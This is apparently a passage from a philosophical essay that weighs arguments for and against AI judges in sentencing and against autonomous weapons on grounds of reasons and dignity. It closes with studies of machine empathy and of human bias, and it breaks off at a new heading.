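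Volokh compares appointing an AI judge with promoting a young lawyer. The partners in a law firm check every brief she drafts until they trust her work, then make her a partner and stop checking. The comparison works well for quality, but it omits Tasioulas's concern that someone answer for each decision. As a partner, the lawyer answers for her own briefs, but nobody answers for the program's individual sentences once a court stops checking it.

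Volokh would say it doesn't matter if no one answers for a machine's decision when the decision is right. He calls a judge's oath and sense of responsibility "means to an end", and the end is fair, sound and efficient results. On his view, we no longer need those means if a machine produces better results. Tasioulas answers that people value an answerable judge even when they strongly disagree with her decision, and that litigants want their day in court even when they expect to lose. Volokh could reply that people have only known courts in which an answerable judge was the best protection against a bad decision, so they may have come to value her for her own sake, and might stop once they trusted the machines.

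Tasioulas uses the choice of a life partner to show that results are not everything. You have reason to choose well, but also to make the choice yourself, even if a government data analyst would choose better. The burglar, however, doesn't choose his sentence, whether a judge or a machine passes it. A closer comparison is a firm that justly dismisses an employee for constant lateness. In one version, her manager tells her and listens to what she has to say. In the other, the payroll system locks her out after the twentieth late arrival, as her contract provides. Many people would feel that the firm had treated her worse in the second version, though the result is the same. Few would think it as bad as dismissing her unjustly. Answerability seems to have some value of its own, but much less than a correct result.

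Real judges also offer less answerability than the argument suggests. Volokh notes that they often rule in a single line, and that most decline to discuss their reasons afterwards. The burglar cannot question his judge. He gets the reasons she gave in court, and perhaps more if an appeal court demands them. Tasioulas replies that a human judge might at least offer something better, so a defendant can reasonably hope for it, whereas that hope would be out of place with a machine. The hope is worth having, but its value depends on how likely it is to come true, and a defendant in an overcrowded court might reasonably give it little weight.

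### Judge and citizen as fellow reasoners

The last part of Tasioulas's case is what he calls reciprocity. A judge and a citizen guide their conduct by the same law, and each can recognise the other as someone who does so. At a trial this becomes a kind of conversation, in which the accused argues that he kept within the law and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered his argument. They meet as human beings and usually also as members of the same political community. Tasioulas thinks the jury extends this relationship by letting ordinary citizens do the judging.

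A machine might also serve the citizen's autonomy better by making legal decisions easier to predict. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a country founded in 2030 in which elected people write the laws and a state language model applies them. The model decides cases and can also give people an opinion before they act. Kieffaber thinks that textualists, who want judges to apply only the words of a statute, ought to welcome it. A shopkeeper who could get a reliable answer before signing a lease could plan with more confidence than she can under human judges, and Tasioulas himself says that the rule of law exists to make such planning possible.

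Tasioulas distinguishes between knowing what officials will do and understanding their reasons for doing it. Drivers can predict a speed camera perfectly, but they have no relationship with it, so reciprocity has to be valuable apart from any help it gives people in planning their lives. The argument will do little to persuade someone who doesn't already care about being judged by a fellow citizen.

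Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, largely agrees with Tasioulas, but in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* she points out that juries give no reasons and that nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions, yet the public accepts their verdicts. She suggests that machine judges may therefore trouble people because they lack the human and moral setting that people associate with justice, not because they give no explanation. Juries usually decide only whether the accused committed the crime, so they are a weaker comparison for sentencing, where judges do give reasons. Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls juries the one objection he may need to keep worrying about. He suggests, among other things, that questions of fact don't need the kind of reason he demands, and he accepts that an AI juror might then be unobjectionable.

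### Telling an offender how wrong he was

Taylor's argument in *Justice by Algorithm* concerns what a sentence communicates. It draws on Joel Feinberg, who thought that punishment differs from a mere penalty, such as a parking fine, because it expresses the community's resentment and disapproval. On Feinberg's view this expression does useful work. The state disowns the crime, which it might otherwise seem to tolerate, and clears innocent people of suspicion. Taylor adds that it shows victims that their rights count. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a punishment also conveys a degree, telling the criminal "this is how wrong what you did was". Taylor uses these ideas against Judge Joe, who always follows his program, roughly as follows:

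1. It is valuable for a sentence to tell the offender, in public, how wrong his act was.
2. A sentence does this only if somebody with the standing to condemn him set it according to their own view of how wrong the act was.
3. Joe gives whatever sentence the program recommends, without forming a view of his own.
4. So when Joe gives one burglar five years and another two, he does not express the opinion that the first burglary was worse.

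Many philosophers reject Feinberg's theory because prison seems far too harsh a way to send a message when a public statement would do. Taylor thinks his argument survives this objection, since he does not use the message to justify prison. If prison is justified on other grounds, such as deterrence or desert, judges will have to pass sentences anyway. Condemning the offender in the process adds no hardship, so even someone who rejects Feinberg's theory can welcome the condemnation.

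A critic replied to Taylor in 2024 in the same journal, *Criminal Justice Ethics*, and first questioned whether sentencing needs to condemn anyone. If condemnation matters because of its effects, such as restoring victims' self-respect, Taylor must show that sentencing has those effects and that nothing else already produces them. The guilty verdict already condemns the offender, and on Feinberg's theory so does the punishment. A reviewer of the reply suggested that condemnation may begin even earlier, when the state makes the act a crime. The benefits of using a program, such as more consistent sentences and faster trials, might also outweigh any loss. If condemnation matters because offenders deserve it, then a man who deserves the condemnation conveyed by two years in prison will receive it by serving two years, however the court decided on that sentence.

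The critic then supposes that sentencing should condemn, and asks why Joe fails to do it. If Judy and Joe each tell an offender that what he did was wrong and that he will go to prison for a year, everyone who hears them takes this as condemnation. Joe speaks as publicly as Judy does, and nobody can see everything that went on in her mind either. Lacking the right attitude wouldn't explain the failure, since judges deal with many petty thefts without feeling much and pity some of the people they sentence, while Joe knows what the offender did and may strongly disapprove of it. A sentence can also condemn without coming from the judge's own reasoning and values. Some countries fix the fine for minor shoplifting, and a judge who imposes it still condemns the thief. Judges who oppose "three strikes" laws, which set long terms for repeat offenders, still condemn the people they sentence under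 them. Joe also has the authority to speak for the public, since he holds the same office as Judy and passes the same sentences.

The critic's last example is a president who apologises to a minority the state has mistreated. She promises compensation and, because the sums are complicated, leaves them to an algorithm. It would be strange to say this voided her apology.

These examples do show that Joe condemns the burglar for burglary. But the comparison with the apology omits what matters most to Taylor, who holds that the length of a sentence measures how wrong the act was. The president's payments can simply reflect what the victims lost, without measuring her regret. If she had said that each payment showed how seriously the state took that person's suffering, a victim who learned that nobody had looked at her case would have reason to doubt that claim, though not the apology itself.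 Similarly, Joe can tell the burglar that he did wrong, but he isn't telling him how wrong when he gives him four years.

When a program sets the sentence, a person might still be condemning the offender through it. When a legislature fixes the fine for shoplifting, it decides how serious such thefts are, and the judge passes on that decision. A sentencing commission, which writes guidelines for judges, could do this in more detail, adding a set number of months if a burglar broke in at night and a set number if the family was at home. A program that only added up those months would convey the commission's condemnation. The burglar could complain that the commission had judged only his type of burglary and that nobody had judged his, but a shoplifter who pays a fixed fine is in the same position. If a program had instead learned its sentences from thousands of old cases, perhaps nobody would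 ever have decided how much worse it is to break in at night. Taylor's objection is much stronger against that program. He allows that people who design a program could do the condemning, as long as they act for the public and are responsible for what it recommends.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that a defendant can be denied something he is owed even if the law has condemned him and the sentence is correct. She starts from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, the regard owed to anyone simply as a person. In her view, when a decision will change the course of someone's life, this respect requires a person to endorse the decision for him in particular, knowing what it will do to his life. She calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. Judges owe it to defendants, and doctors to patients, because of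 their relationship. If a judge only reports a program's output, neither the judge nor the program has borne the weight, so the defendant is denied the respect he is due.

In Susienka's cases, nothing has to have gone wrong, and everybody can see that the judge had the duty to decide and passed it to a machine. This makes them different from a responsibility gap.

Susienka argues that a program does not respect people equally just by treating them all alike, because a person can receive the same treatment as everyone else without anyone having recognised him as an equal. In reply to the objection that AI systems are now agents, she says that they can pursue goals and respond to their surroundings but cannot take on moral responsibility, because they are not aware of themselves and do not share our vulnerability. Even if they could, she thinks we should still ask whether we may hand over obligations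 that we owe to one another.

She also objects that programs judge people by statistics, such as what usually happens with others from the same postcode, when a defendant deserves to be judged as an individual. This objection is weaker, because judges generalise too. As Volokh points out, they distrust testimony from a litigant's close friend because friends tend to be biased. A program that sentenced as well as a good judge would also have to consider what the defendant planned and why, not just where he lives.

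It is harder to say what the burglar gains when his judge feels the weight of the decision, since she may lose sleep over his sentence without his ever knowing. A judge who feels what four years would mean will probably be more careful, but the program is already assumed to get results as good as hers. The remaining gain is that someone with power over him saw that his life mattered. If a hospital told a patient by text message that he was dying, almost anyone would say it had treated him badly, even if a doctor would have given him the same diagnosis in person. But Susienka wants the same person to make the decision and communicate it, and this example only supports having a person communicate it, because the doctor who breaks the news kindly need not have made the diagnosis.

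Susienka thinks the people who hand over decisions also lose something. A judge who has to send a particular man to prison must keep asking whether the law that requires it is just. If a program sentences him instead, she may stop asking, and citizens may gradually stop feeling responsible for what their courts do. This is plausible, though Susienka offers no evidence that it has happened. The loss would also fall more on the public than on the burglar, whose sentence is correct either way.

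### Overworked judges and fixed penalties

A judge might have forty minor cases to hear in one morning, each with a penalty fixed by law. She reads the charge, looks up the penalty and announces it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would accept her decisions because she bases them on a rule. Tasioulas could say that she is committed to the law and answers for applying it, though she hardly talks to anyone. By Taylor's test she seems to condemn nobody, since the penalties do not reflect her own view of each offence, so he would have to say that the legislature condemns the defendants through her. Susienka would probably say that she fails them. The defendants would lose very little if a program applied the same penalties instead.

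Defenders of human judges can answer that slow courts are a reason to hire more judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that courts are slow because governments underfund them, and that governments can fix this without giving up decisions based on reasons. But Tasioulas mentions backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Someone who waits years for a hearing has no answerable judge in the meantime, and may prefer a correct decision from a program this month. Tasioulas allows for this, since he expects machines to be acceptable in some kinds of case and not in others.

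Susienka would also let people choose a machine. She says a defendant from a group that the courts have long treated unfairly might prefer one, and she does not think we should stop him. This makes sense if the thing he would lose is owed to him, because people can usually give up what they are owed. Volokh expects businesses to do that by agreeing to let AI arbitrators settle their disputes. But Taylor values condemnation largely for the sake of victims and the public. If the burglar chose a program that condemned nobody, the family whose house he broke into could still object.

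## Reasons and dignity in killing by machine

An army does not owe an enemy soldier the hearing and judgment that a court owes a burglar, and the law of war lets it kill him in his sleep. He therefore cannot complain that a machine deprived him of truthful reasons or of a judge who condemned him, because a human attacker would not have given him these either. Philosophers who think an autonomous weapon wrongs even a lawful target have relied on two other ideas. Some hold that whoever kills in war must do it for the right reasons, which a machine cannot have. Others hold that letting a machine decide to kill a human being violates his dignity.

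### Whether judgement follows rules

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published the best-known argument from reasons in 2015. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could not overcome and that would not apply equally to machines most people welcome, such as driverless cars.

One argument against autonomous weapons starts from the claims that a programmer has to give a machine rules and that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules. It draws on John McDowell, who argued that any code of conduct, however subtle, would sooner or later require something that a decent person could see was wrong. Suppose an army programs a weapon to spare anyone who drops his rifle. The rule protects a man who is surrendering, but also one who has dropped his rifle to pick up a grenade launcher. The programmers can add an exception for grenade launchers, but they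 will then need another for the man who picks one up to hand it over.

*Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the argument and finds it overconfident. Programmers don't have to write down a machine's principles, because it can learn its own from many examples. Engineers now build most advanced AI this way, so the first claim looks dated. Purves and his colleagues can still doubt that such a machine has judgement of its own. But they concede that a machine might detect more than a soldier and react faster, and so make fewer mistakes. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with none that does so 5 per cent of the time. To prefer the soldier, we would have to value his judgement for something other than its results.

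### The soldier who kills out of hatred

Purves and his colleagues think it matters why a soldier kills, even when he follows the rules of war. They imagine a soldier who hates everyone of a certain ethnicity and would kill them at home if he could get away with it. When a country where most people belong to that group invades his, he gladly enlists. He kills many of the invaders, but never a civilian or a prisoner. His side is defending itself and all his victims are lawful targets, yet most of us think there is something wrong with what he does, and the three philosophers attribute this to his reasons. They also imagine a sociopath who follows the rules but cannot see why they matter. A few such men will always get into an army, but it would be troubling if a government recruited them as a matter of policy.

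The three philosophers think an autonomous weapon is in the sociopath's position. On one theory, a person acts for a reason when a belief and a desire together lead him to act, as when he wants a drink and believes there is water in the glass. On another, he acts for a reason when he takes some fact to count in favour of what he does. The philosophers think a machine has neither beliefs and desires nor any sense of what counts in favour of an action. They therefore reject Sparrow's earlier assumption that the aircraft in his example, which bombed surrendering men, had reasons of its own.

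The hater wants his victims dead because of what they are, and a machine cannot wrong anybody in that way because it wants nothing. The sociopath is the closer comparison, but much of our unease about him is fear of what he will do when no rule applies or nobody is watching. The equal-performance assumption removes that fear. If we could be certain that he would treat every prisoner and every farmer as a decent soldier would, it is hard to see what complaint his victims could have against him that they could not also have against the decent soldier.

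Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies to Purves and his colleagues that soldiers do not necessarily act ideally, and that deploying autonomous weapons can be morally preferable. Driverless cars raise a further difficulty for the argument that a decision to kill needs the right motive. A car that swerves to avoid a child does not do it out of concern for her, and nobody minds. A defender of the argument can answer that killing is the weapon's purpose, while a car has to choose between lives only incidentally. That explains why the weapon's decisions are graver, but not why grave decisions need a motive as well as a good result.

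### Whose intention has to be right

Purves and his colleagues also appeal to a long tradition in the ethics of war. Augustine thought that the real evils in war were the love of violence and vengeful cruelty, and Aquinas made right intention one of the conditions of a just war. This condition rules out a war in which a government uses a just cause, such as stopping a massacre across the border, as a pretext for seizing an oilfield. An army sent for that purpose is likely to stay long after the massacre has stopped. International law leaves the condition out, and some writers defend the omission, arguing that outsiders can seldom tell what a government intends.

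In this form, the condition applies to the people who take a country to war, and they can meet or fail it with any kind of weapon. A commander planning an attack must meet a narrower one, which is to aim at a military target and not at civilians, whatever he feels about the enemy. He can still meet it when he sends an autonomous weapon.

The argument therefore has to apply to the individual who kills. Some critics say that a soldier acts for the state, so his private motives don't matter. Purves and his colleagues answer that we care about a police officer's motives even when she is on duty. We do, but because her motives can affect whom she arrests. If she arrests only black shoplifters, a guilty man can complain that she would have let a white man go. The victims of a soldier who hates his enemies can make the same complaint only if he spares other enemies whom he ought to have fought.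 If he fights them all alike, his hatred makes him a bad man, but it is less clear that it gives his victims a complaint.

Perhaps the commander's reasons are enough. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who thinks a weapon does not have to be a sophisticated moral thinker, provided that a conscientious officer uses it only where it can identify people whom it is permissible to kill. Suppose an officer sends a drone to destroy tanks in a valley that all the civilians have left. The crews die because they are fighting in enemy tanks, which is the officer's reason for the attack. It is a good reason, and she holds it even though she has never seen the crews.

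This is harder to say when the weapon has learned its own way of recognising fighters. Marta Bo, an international lawyer, notes that current targeting software can count regularly changing one's phone number as one sign that a man is a combatant. An officer who relies on the software means to kill fighters, but a particular man may die because of a pattern she does not know about and would not have accepted as a reason. The argument from reasons has some force against such a weapon. It has as much force against a piloted drone whose crew follows the same software, so autonomy is not really the problem.

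### What dignity is supposed to protect

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the second objection to the Human Rights Council in a 2013 report. He feared that people who could kill their enemies at the press of a button would come to see them as vermin. In later work he argued that someone must consider each case before a person is killed. In his view, a machine does not understand the value of a life, so any death it decides on is arbitrary, even if the target is lawful. Yet he conceded in the 2013 report that there might be an obligation to use machines if they could follow the law of war better than soldiers do, a point cited in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023).

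*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) shows that critics of these weapons have different victims in mind. Heyns is concerned chiefly with the person targeted, whom the machine treats as an object to destroy, but also with the people in whose name the army fights, who lose the chance to make a moral decision. Ozlem Ulgen, a legal scholar, objects that one side's combatants escape all physical risk while the other side's face more, which denies that they are equals. For the philosopher Peter Asaro, the wrong is partly a legal one. He argues that the rules of war presuppose human combatants who interpret them, and that nobody may delegate the duty to weigh the evidence before taking a life.

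Two of these complaints are fairly easy to answer. People still make a moral decision when they send an autonomous weapon, as a general does when he orders an attack from another continent. Ulgen's complaint about risk also applies to snipers and high-altitude bombers. Heller adds that exposing soldiers to avoidable danger just to be fair to the enemy would only increase the number of dead. The remaining complaint concerns the person targeted.

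Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, addresses Heyns's charge that death by machine is arbitrary. If a weapon reliably attacks only lawful targets, it must be responding to whatever makes them lawful, so its choices cannot be arbitrary in the ordinary sense. Heyns can say that by "arbitrary" he means "without human deliberation", but that only restates his claim that a human must deliberate, without giving a reason for it.

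Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, suspects that much talk of dignity is a way of expressing disgust without giving a reason. The concept's openness allows this, though he thinks that openness is useful in politics because it lets fierce adversaries agree on a text. On Zając's reading of him, a violation of dignity must involve a serious violation of somebody's basic rights, and nobody could sensibly say, "None of my rights were violated but my human dignity was."

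A defender could reply that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision. He would then have to explain where that right comes from, and citing dignity would be circular. Zając still thinks dignity is a usable concept if it means the worth every human being has simply as a human being. The critics then have to show how a lawful killing by a machine denies that worth when a lawful killing by a soldier does not.

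### Respect between killer and killed

Sparrow gave the most careful answer in 2016, starting from an essay that Thomas Nagel wrote during the Vietnam War. Nagel argued that whatever we deliberately do to a person, even in war, must be aimed at him as a person. Shooting at a machine-gunner meets this condition because it responds to him and what he is doing, while shooting his children to distract him does not. On this account, a person can kill an enemy and still respect him, as long as a certain relation holds between them. Sparrow worried that when a machine picks the target, there is in a sense nobody who decided that the man should die, and so nobody to stand in that relation to him.

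He then found a difficulty in his own argument. Unless machines become moral agents, we can treat a robot as a tool with which an officer kills people. The officer does not know who those people will be, but an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not know either. If the second officer can respect the people she kills, it is not obvious why the first cannot.

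Sparrow therefore fell back on convention. What counts as respect depends partly on what people generally understand by it. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no pain, but we treat it as a crime because it expresses contempt. Different societies have had different ideas of what counts as mutilation. Sparrow thought most people already feel that sending a robot to kill somebody expresses contempt for his life. He considered that feeling enough to justify a treaty against such weapons, though he admitted that relying on convention made the case weaker than their critics might like.

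The objection that killing by robot insults the enemy is weaker than the objection to mistreating corpses in two ways. First, people's revulsion at the robots may rest partly on the belief that they will make terrible mistakes. If the robots stopped making them, the revulsion might fade, and the objection with it. Second, nobody dies because a corpse is left alone, but if a particular robot would kill fewer bystanders than soldiers would, sending soldiers to avoid insulting the enemy would mean more bystanders die.

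### Violence by the non-conscious

Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, asks which property of the machine is supposed to violate dignity. A weapon that risked its own destruction to avoid killing, as Arkin hopes robots will, would give more weight to human life than an exhausted soldier might. Haiden suspects that Heyns would still object to it, so the objection must be to the machine's lack of consciousness rather than to thoughtlessness or carelessness. Unlike the soldier it kills, a drone has no subjective experience. It may have the preservation of his life among its goals, but it cannot appreciate that he has a point of view of his own.

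Haiden connects this with recognition respect, which Susienka thinks a judge owes to a defendant. On the theory he borrows, we owe it to other people because each of them is the centre of a life experienced from the inside. A customer who treats a waiter as part of the scenery has forgotten this, but a machine was never aware of it.

This makes the objection clearer and also changes what follows from it. On this theory, a conscious robot could kill without violating anyone's dignity. Critics who want a fellow human being to decide would not accept that. The theory also does not show that one conscious mind in the chain, such as the commander's, is not enough.

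Haiden does not think that violence of this kind necessarily violates dignity. He finds Heyns's fear about vermin speculative, because a government could require its commanders to count and justify every death. He takes more seriously the view that choosing a non-conscious killer signals disrespect, and compares that choice to a newspaper's decision to send a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. Even if she does her job conscientiously, the pianist may reasonably feel slighted, but he may also be pleased if she is widely read and her review will help his career. An enemy soldier might likewise see contempt in an army's use of robots, or consideration in its choice of a weapon that never fires at the wounded. Haiden concludes that we have to settle which acts express respect for conscious beings before we can say whether these weapons violate their dignity.

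### Landmines, shells and frightened conscripts

Armies have long killed people nobody individually selected, so critics of autonomous weapons have to explain what is new about killing with them. The table compares five ways an enemy soldier might die.

| How he dies | Did anyone choose him? | Did anyone judge the attack justified? |
|---|---|---|
| He steps on a landmine | No | At most when somebody laid it, perhaps years before |
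| A shell hits his trench | No, the gunners chose the trench | Yes, shortly before |
| A cruise missile hits his headquarters | No, the planners chose the building | Yes, hours or days before |
| A frightened conscript shoots him by reflex | Barely | No |
| An autonomous weapon attacks him | No, an officer chose an area and a type of target | Yes, before sending it |

Autonomous weapons do no worse on either question than some ways of killing that most people accept. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* argues that to justify a ban on grounds of dignity, critics need to identify a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always conflicts with dignity. They have struggled to agree on one.

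Heller makes the comparison most forcefully. The people a B-52 bombs from 25,000 feet are as faceless to its crew as a robot's victims are to whoever sent it. American drone crews have mostly attacked groups of unidentified men who behaved like militants. Human killers also don't reliably feel the gravity of what they do. One drone pilot said that killing people was "like squashing an ant", and most soldiers in a firefight simply want to survive.

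The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks there is still a difference, because whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, and so does not intend any particular attack. Heller answers that this was already true of the Mark 46 torpedo, which has pursued any submarine in range since the early 1960s, and of a Cold War mine that detected Soviet submarines by sound. It is also true of barrage fire, which armies use to fill an area without aiming at anyone in it.

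These examples prove less than Heller wants. A Soviet submarine is a warship, so the people who laid the mine had already settled that whatever it attacked would be a lawful target. Gunners who lay down a barrage have to make the same judgement about everyone in the area. Neither weapon has to tell a fighter from a farmer, so the comparison justifies using autonomous weapons at sea or on an emptied battlefield, if the older ones were acceptable there. Over a village, an autonomous weapon would have to draw that distinction itself, and Bo argues that recognising objects is not enough for this, because deciding who is a lawful target takes judgement about context. Under the equal-performance assumption, the weapon draws the line in the right place, but it remains open whether the officer could endorse how it does so.

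Another response to Heller is to accept the comparison and condemn the older weapons too. Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons are not the only ones that compromise dignity, so she advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone. Many people feel uneasy about landmines, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, but the ban owes a great deal to the number of civilians who stepped on them. Purves and his colleagues admit that their argument counts against a mine that could recognise soldiers and let children walk past, but not against an ordinary mine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They also admit that the first would be better at sparing civilians. Their argument should not carry much weight if it raises an objection to the safer mine that does not apply to the more dangerous one.

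The frightened conscript, who kills without thinking, is a problem for Heyns. Heyns says that some humans don't understand what killing means, but that machines never will. On that view, the conscript's victim is better off only because his killer could have considered him. Sparrow's version fits the case better, because a conscript who fires in terror at a man with a rifle is at least responding to that man. But a gunner shelling an unseen trench is not responding to anyone in it.

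Some critics appeal instead to what the victims feel. Ulgen cites evidence from Yemen that people suffer more psychological harm from the prospect of death by machine. Heller points out that the drones there had human pilots, and that somebody under a bomb cannot know whether a person or a program released it. His point refutes the claim about suffering, but killing by machine could still be disrespectful even if the victim never knows. As Haiden notes, a man can violate his wife's dignity by an affair she never discovers. If the manner of death matters, though, so does how long it takes. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, in the German military ethics journal *Ethik und Militär*, raises the question of whether a precise weapon that kills at once might be more dignified than inaccurate weapons, which have always caused slow deaths.

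### The soldier's complaint and the civilian's

Birnbacher thinks only civilians could complain that being killed by machine violates their dignity. Soldiers, he writes, "are part of the game". Zając rightly rejects this, because the law protects soldiers too. An army may not kill them by pretending to surrender, or with weapons that cause needless suffering, so it is fair to ask whether killing them by machine should also be forbidden.

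*Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, suggests that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only in favour of other human agents, so whoever sends a machine against them breaks a kind of contract. The idea explains why only soldiers would have this complaint. But a conscript never agreed to such a contract, so we have to ask what terms he would have wanted. He would surely insist that the enemy accept his surrender. It is much less obvious that he would insist on a human attacker, especially if his own side then had to send men like him to do work that machines could do.

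The case for an individual human decision is stronger in policing than in war. An army may attack a soldier because of the side he fights on, but the police may shoot a suspect only because of what he is doing at that moment, so somebody has to judge that he in particular leaves them no choice. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) covers police use of autonomous weapons as well as war. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) quotes Heyns, who called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity".

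A civilian near a battle has given up none of her rights. If a weapon kills her, her complaint is that she should not have died, and beforehand her main interest is that the attacker make as few mistakes as possible. If an attacker kills her while aiming at someone else, his good reasons for wanting that person dead do her no good. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that campaigners who talk mostly about civilians seem to imply that killing soldiers by machine is acceptable as long as civilians are safe. They find that troubling and want the campaign to put dignity first.

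The two complaints can conflict. Suppose an operation will kill 50 enemy soldiers whether an army uses its own soldiers or autonomous weapons. Its soldiers would also kill five bystanders, and the weapons would kill four. The 50 complain about the manner of their deaths, but one bystander's life depends on the choice. Her life is plainly more important than how they die, and many of the 50 might agree, since they may well be fighting to defend people like her.

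Heller cites several critics who refuse this kind of trade altogether and would forbid autonomous weapons however well they performed. He thinks nobody can refute them, only reject their premises. They can point to cases in which dignity forbids an act that would save lives. Germany's constitutional court, for example, ruled that the armed forces may not shoot down a hijacked airliner, even to protect people on the ground, because that would use the passengers as a means. But that ruling protects the lives of innocent passengers, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons would not save the 50 soldiers, whom the army may kill in any case. Purves and his colleagues are more flexible. They say that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might very well override their objection.

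Sparrow distrusts the arithmetic for a different reason. He argues that an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three, because we expect soldiers not to kill civilians through negligence at all. He is right about negligent and deliberate killing. But even careful armies kill some bystanders they tried to spare, and killing fewer of them is better. In *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) defend autonomous weapons without adding up lives. Their main question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly.

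The kind of mistake may matter as well as the number. Zając considers the idea that a Canadian soldier would never intentionally shoot a toddler, while nobody could promise the same of a Canadian robot, even one that committed fewer crimes overall. He accepts that an army should not use a weapon capable of rare but monstrous errors. This limit is sensible, although it protects the toddler rather than the enemy soldier.

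If autonomous weapons and human soldiers would kill the same number of bystanders, an army could respect the enemy soldier's objection to being killed by a machine without more civilians dying. It would still have to risk its own soldiers' lives so that a human being could decide to kill him. A piloted drone would avoid that risk, as long as the enemy did not jam it.

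## Empathy and mercy

Tasioulas's human judge can empathise with the burglar and be merciful, as well as give him her reasons. But "empathy" can mean several things, and a machine's lack of one kind may matter much more than its lack of another.

### Working out, sharing and caring

A probation officer who notices that a sullen young man is frightened has worked out what he feels. If her stomach tightens, she shares his fear. If she wants things to go better for him because he is frightened, she cares about him. These three responses often occur separately. A con artist is good at working out what an old woman feels but doesn't care about her. A surgeon may care a great deal about a patient without sharing his fear.

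Judges have to work out what people feel, since a just sentence may depend on whether a burglar was terrified of his brother, or whether he is sorry now. A soldier has to do the same when a man half raises his arms. In *First Steps Towards an Ethics of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Tasioulas quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who thinks people can interpret one another partly because they share a human nature and a way of life. That gives some reason to expect machines to be bad at this, but they do well on written tests. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests of emotional intelligence, which included questions about what somebody in a described situation probably feels. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people who took the tests when psychologists first developed them.

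Nobody in a test question is lying, but a defendant who wants a shorter sentence has every reason to look sorry, whether or not he is. Judges may not be able to tell either, since people in experiments distinguish lies from truths only slightly better than chance. If a machine recognized a defendant's feelings as well as a judge did, he would have little reason to complain that it had none of its own, because he needs this kind of empathy only so that the court understands him correctly.

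Sharing a feeling may also help a court get things right. Tasioulas describes a view, common among virtue ethicists and feminist philosophers, that sound moral reasoning depends on emotions such as guilt, indignation and empathy, because through them we notice that something matters. A judge who felt nothing might read that the burglar's daughter would go into care and pass over it. But under the equal-performance assumption, the machine gives the harm to the daughter its proper weight, so the burglar would have to claim that he is owed the feeling itself. That is hard to believe, because a judge who owed it to him would also owe it to the family he robbed and to everyone else on her list, and nobody can share the dread of forty people in a morning.

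He has a better claim that his judge should care. If she knew exactly what four years would do to him and didn't mind, he could resent her even if the sentence was right, because she ought to have regretted what she had to do. This is close to Susienka's idea that a judge should bear the moral weight of her decisions. But a program cannot care, so it does not slight him by failing to. Any slight would come from the people who chose to have a program do the sentencing. They may care about offenders and show it by making the program lenient, but they do not know that he exists.

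### What studies of empathy measure

Readers often find language models' replies more empathic than people's. Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 medical questions from a public internet forum and had health professionals compare doctors' posted answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were which. They rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's answers as empathic or very empathic, and under 5 per cent of the doctors'. However, the chatbot's answers were about four times as long, and the doctors were volunteers writing in their spare time. Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) found the same preference when trained crisis-line workers wrote the human replies, and it persisted when the raters knew which replies came from a machine.

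These ratings measure how warm the words seemed to readers who, in both studies, were not the people in trouble. They do not show that the writer shared a feeling or cared about anyone, and they are weak evidence of how well it would decide a case. Rubin and colleagues (2025) showed people the same kind of machine-written reply with different labels, and people found it more empathic and comforting when they thought a human had sent it. Since the words did not change, at least part of what people value in empathy is somebody's attention. A contest like Volokh's could score judgments for compassion as well as legal skill, and a machine might well win it. The burglar would then get a kindly written judgment from something that was not being kind to him, which resembles the fool's gold that Tasioulas objected to in explanations.

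People feel empathy, but they distribute it unfairly. In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), Batson and colleagues told volunteers about Sheri, a dying girl on a waiting list for a treatment that would make her more comfortable. The other children on the list were just as ill, but the volunteers heard only Sheri's story. A third of those asked to stay objective moved her ahead of children who had waited longer or needed the treatment more, compared with almost three quarters of those asked to imagine her feelings.

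Sigall and Ostrove (1975) asked students to sentence a woman for burglary. On average, they gave her a little under three years if her photograph was attractive and more than five if it was not. When her crime was a swindle that relied on her looks, the attractive woman got slightly more. Students may not sentence as judges do, but there is some evidence from real courts too. Shayo and Zussman (2011) studied Israeli small claims courts, where cases are assigned to judges largely at random. Judges were 17 to 20 per cent more likely to accept a claim if the plaintiff shared their ethnicity, Jewish or Arab, and the gap widened after terrorist attacks nearby. But Ash and colleagues found no sign in millions of Indian criminal cases that judges favoured defendants of their own sex or religion. All of these studies measured decisions rather than empathy, so empathy is only a likely cause of the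 differences.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

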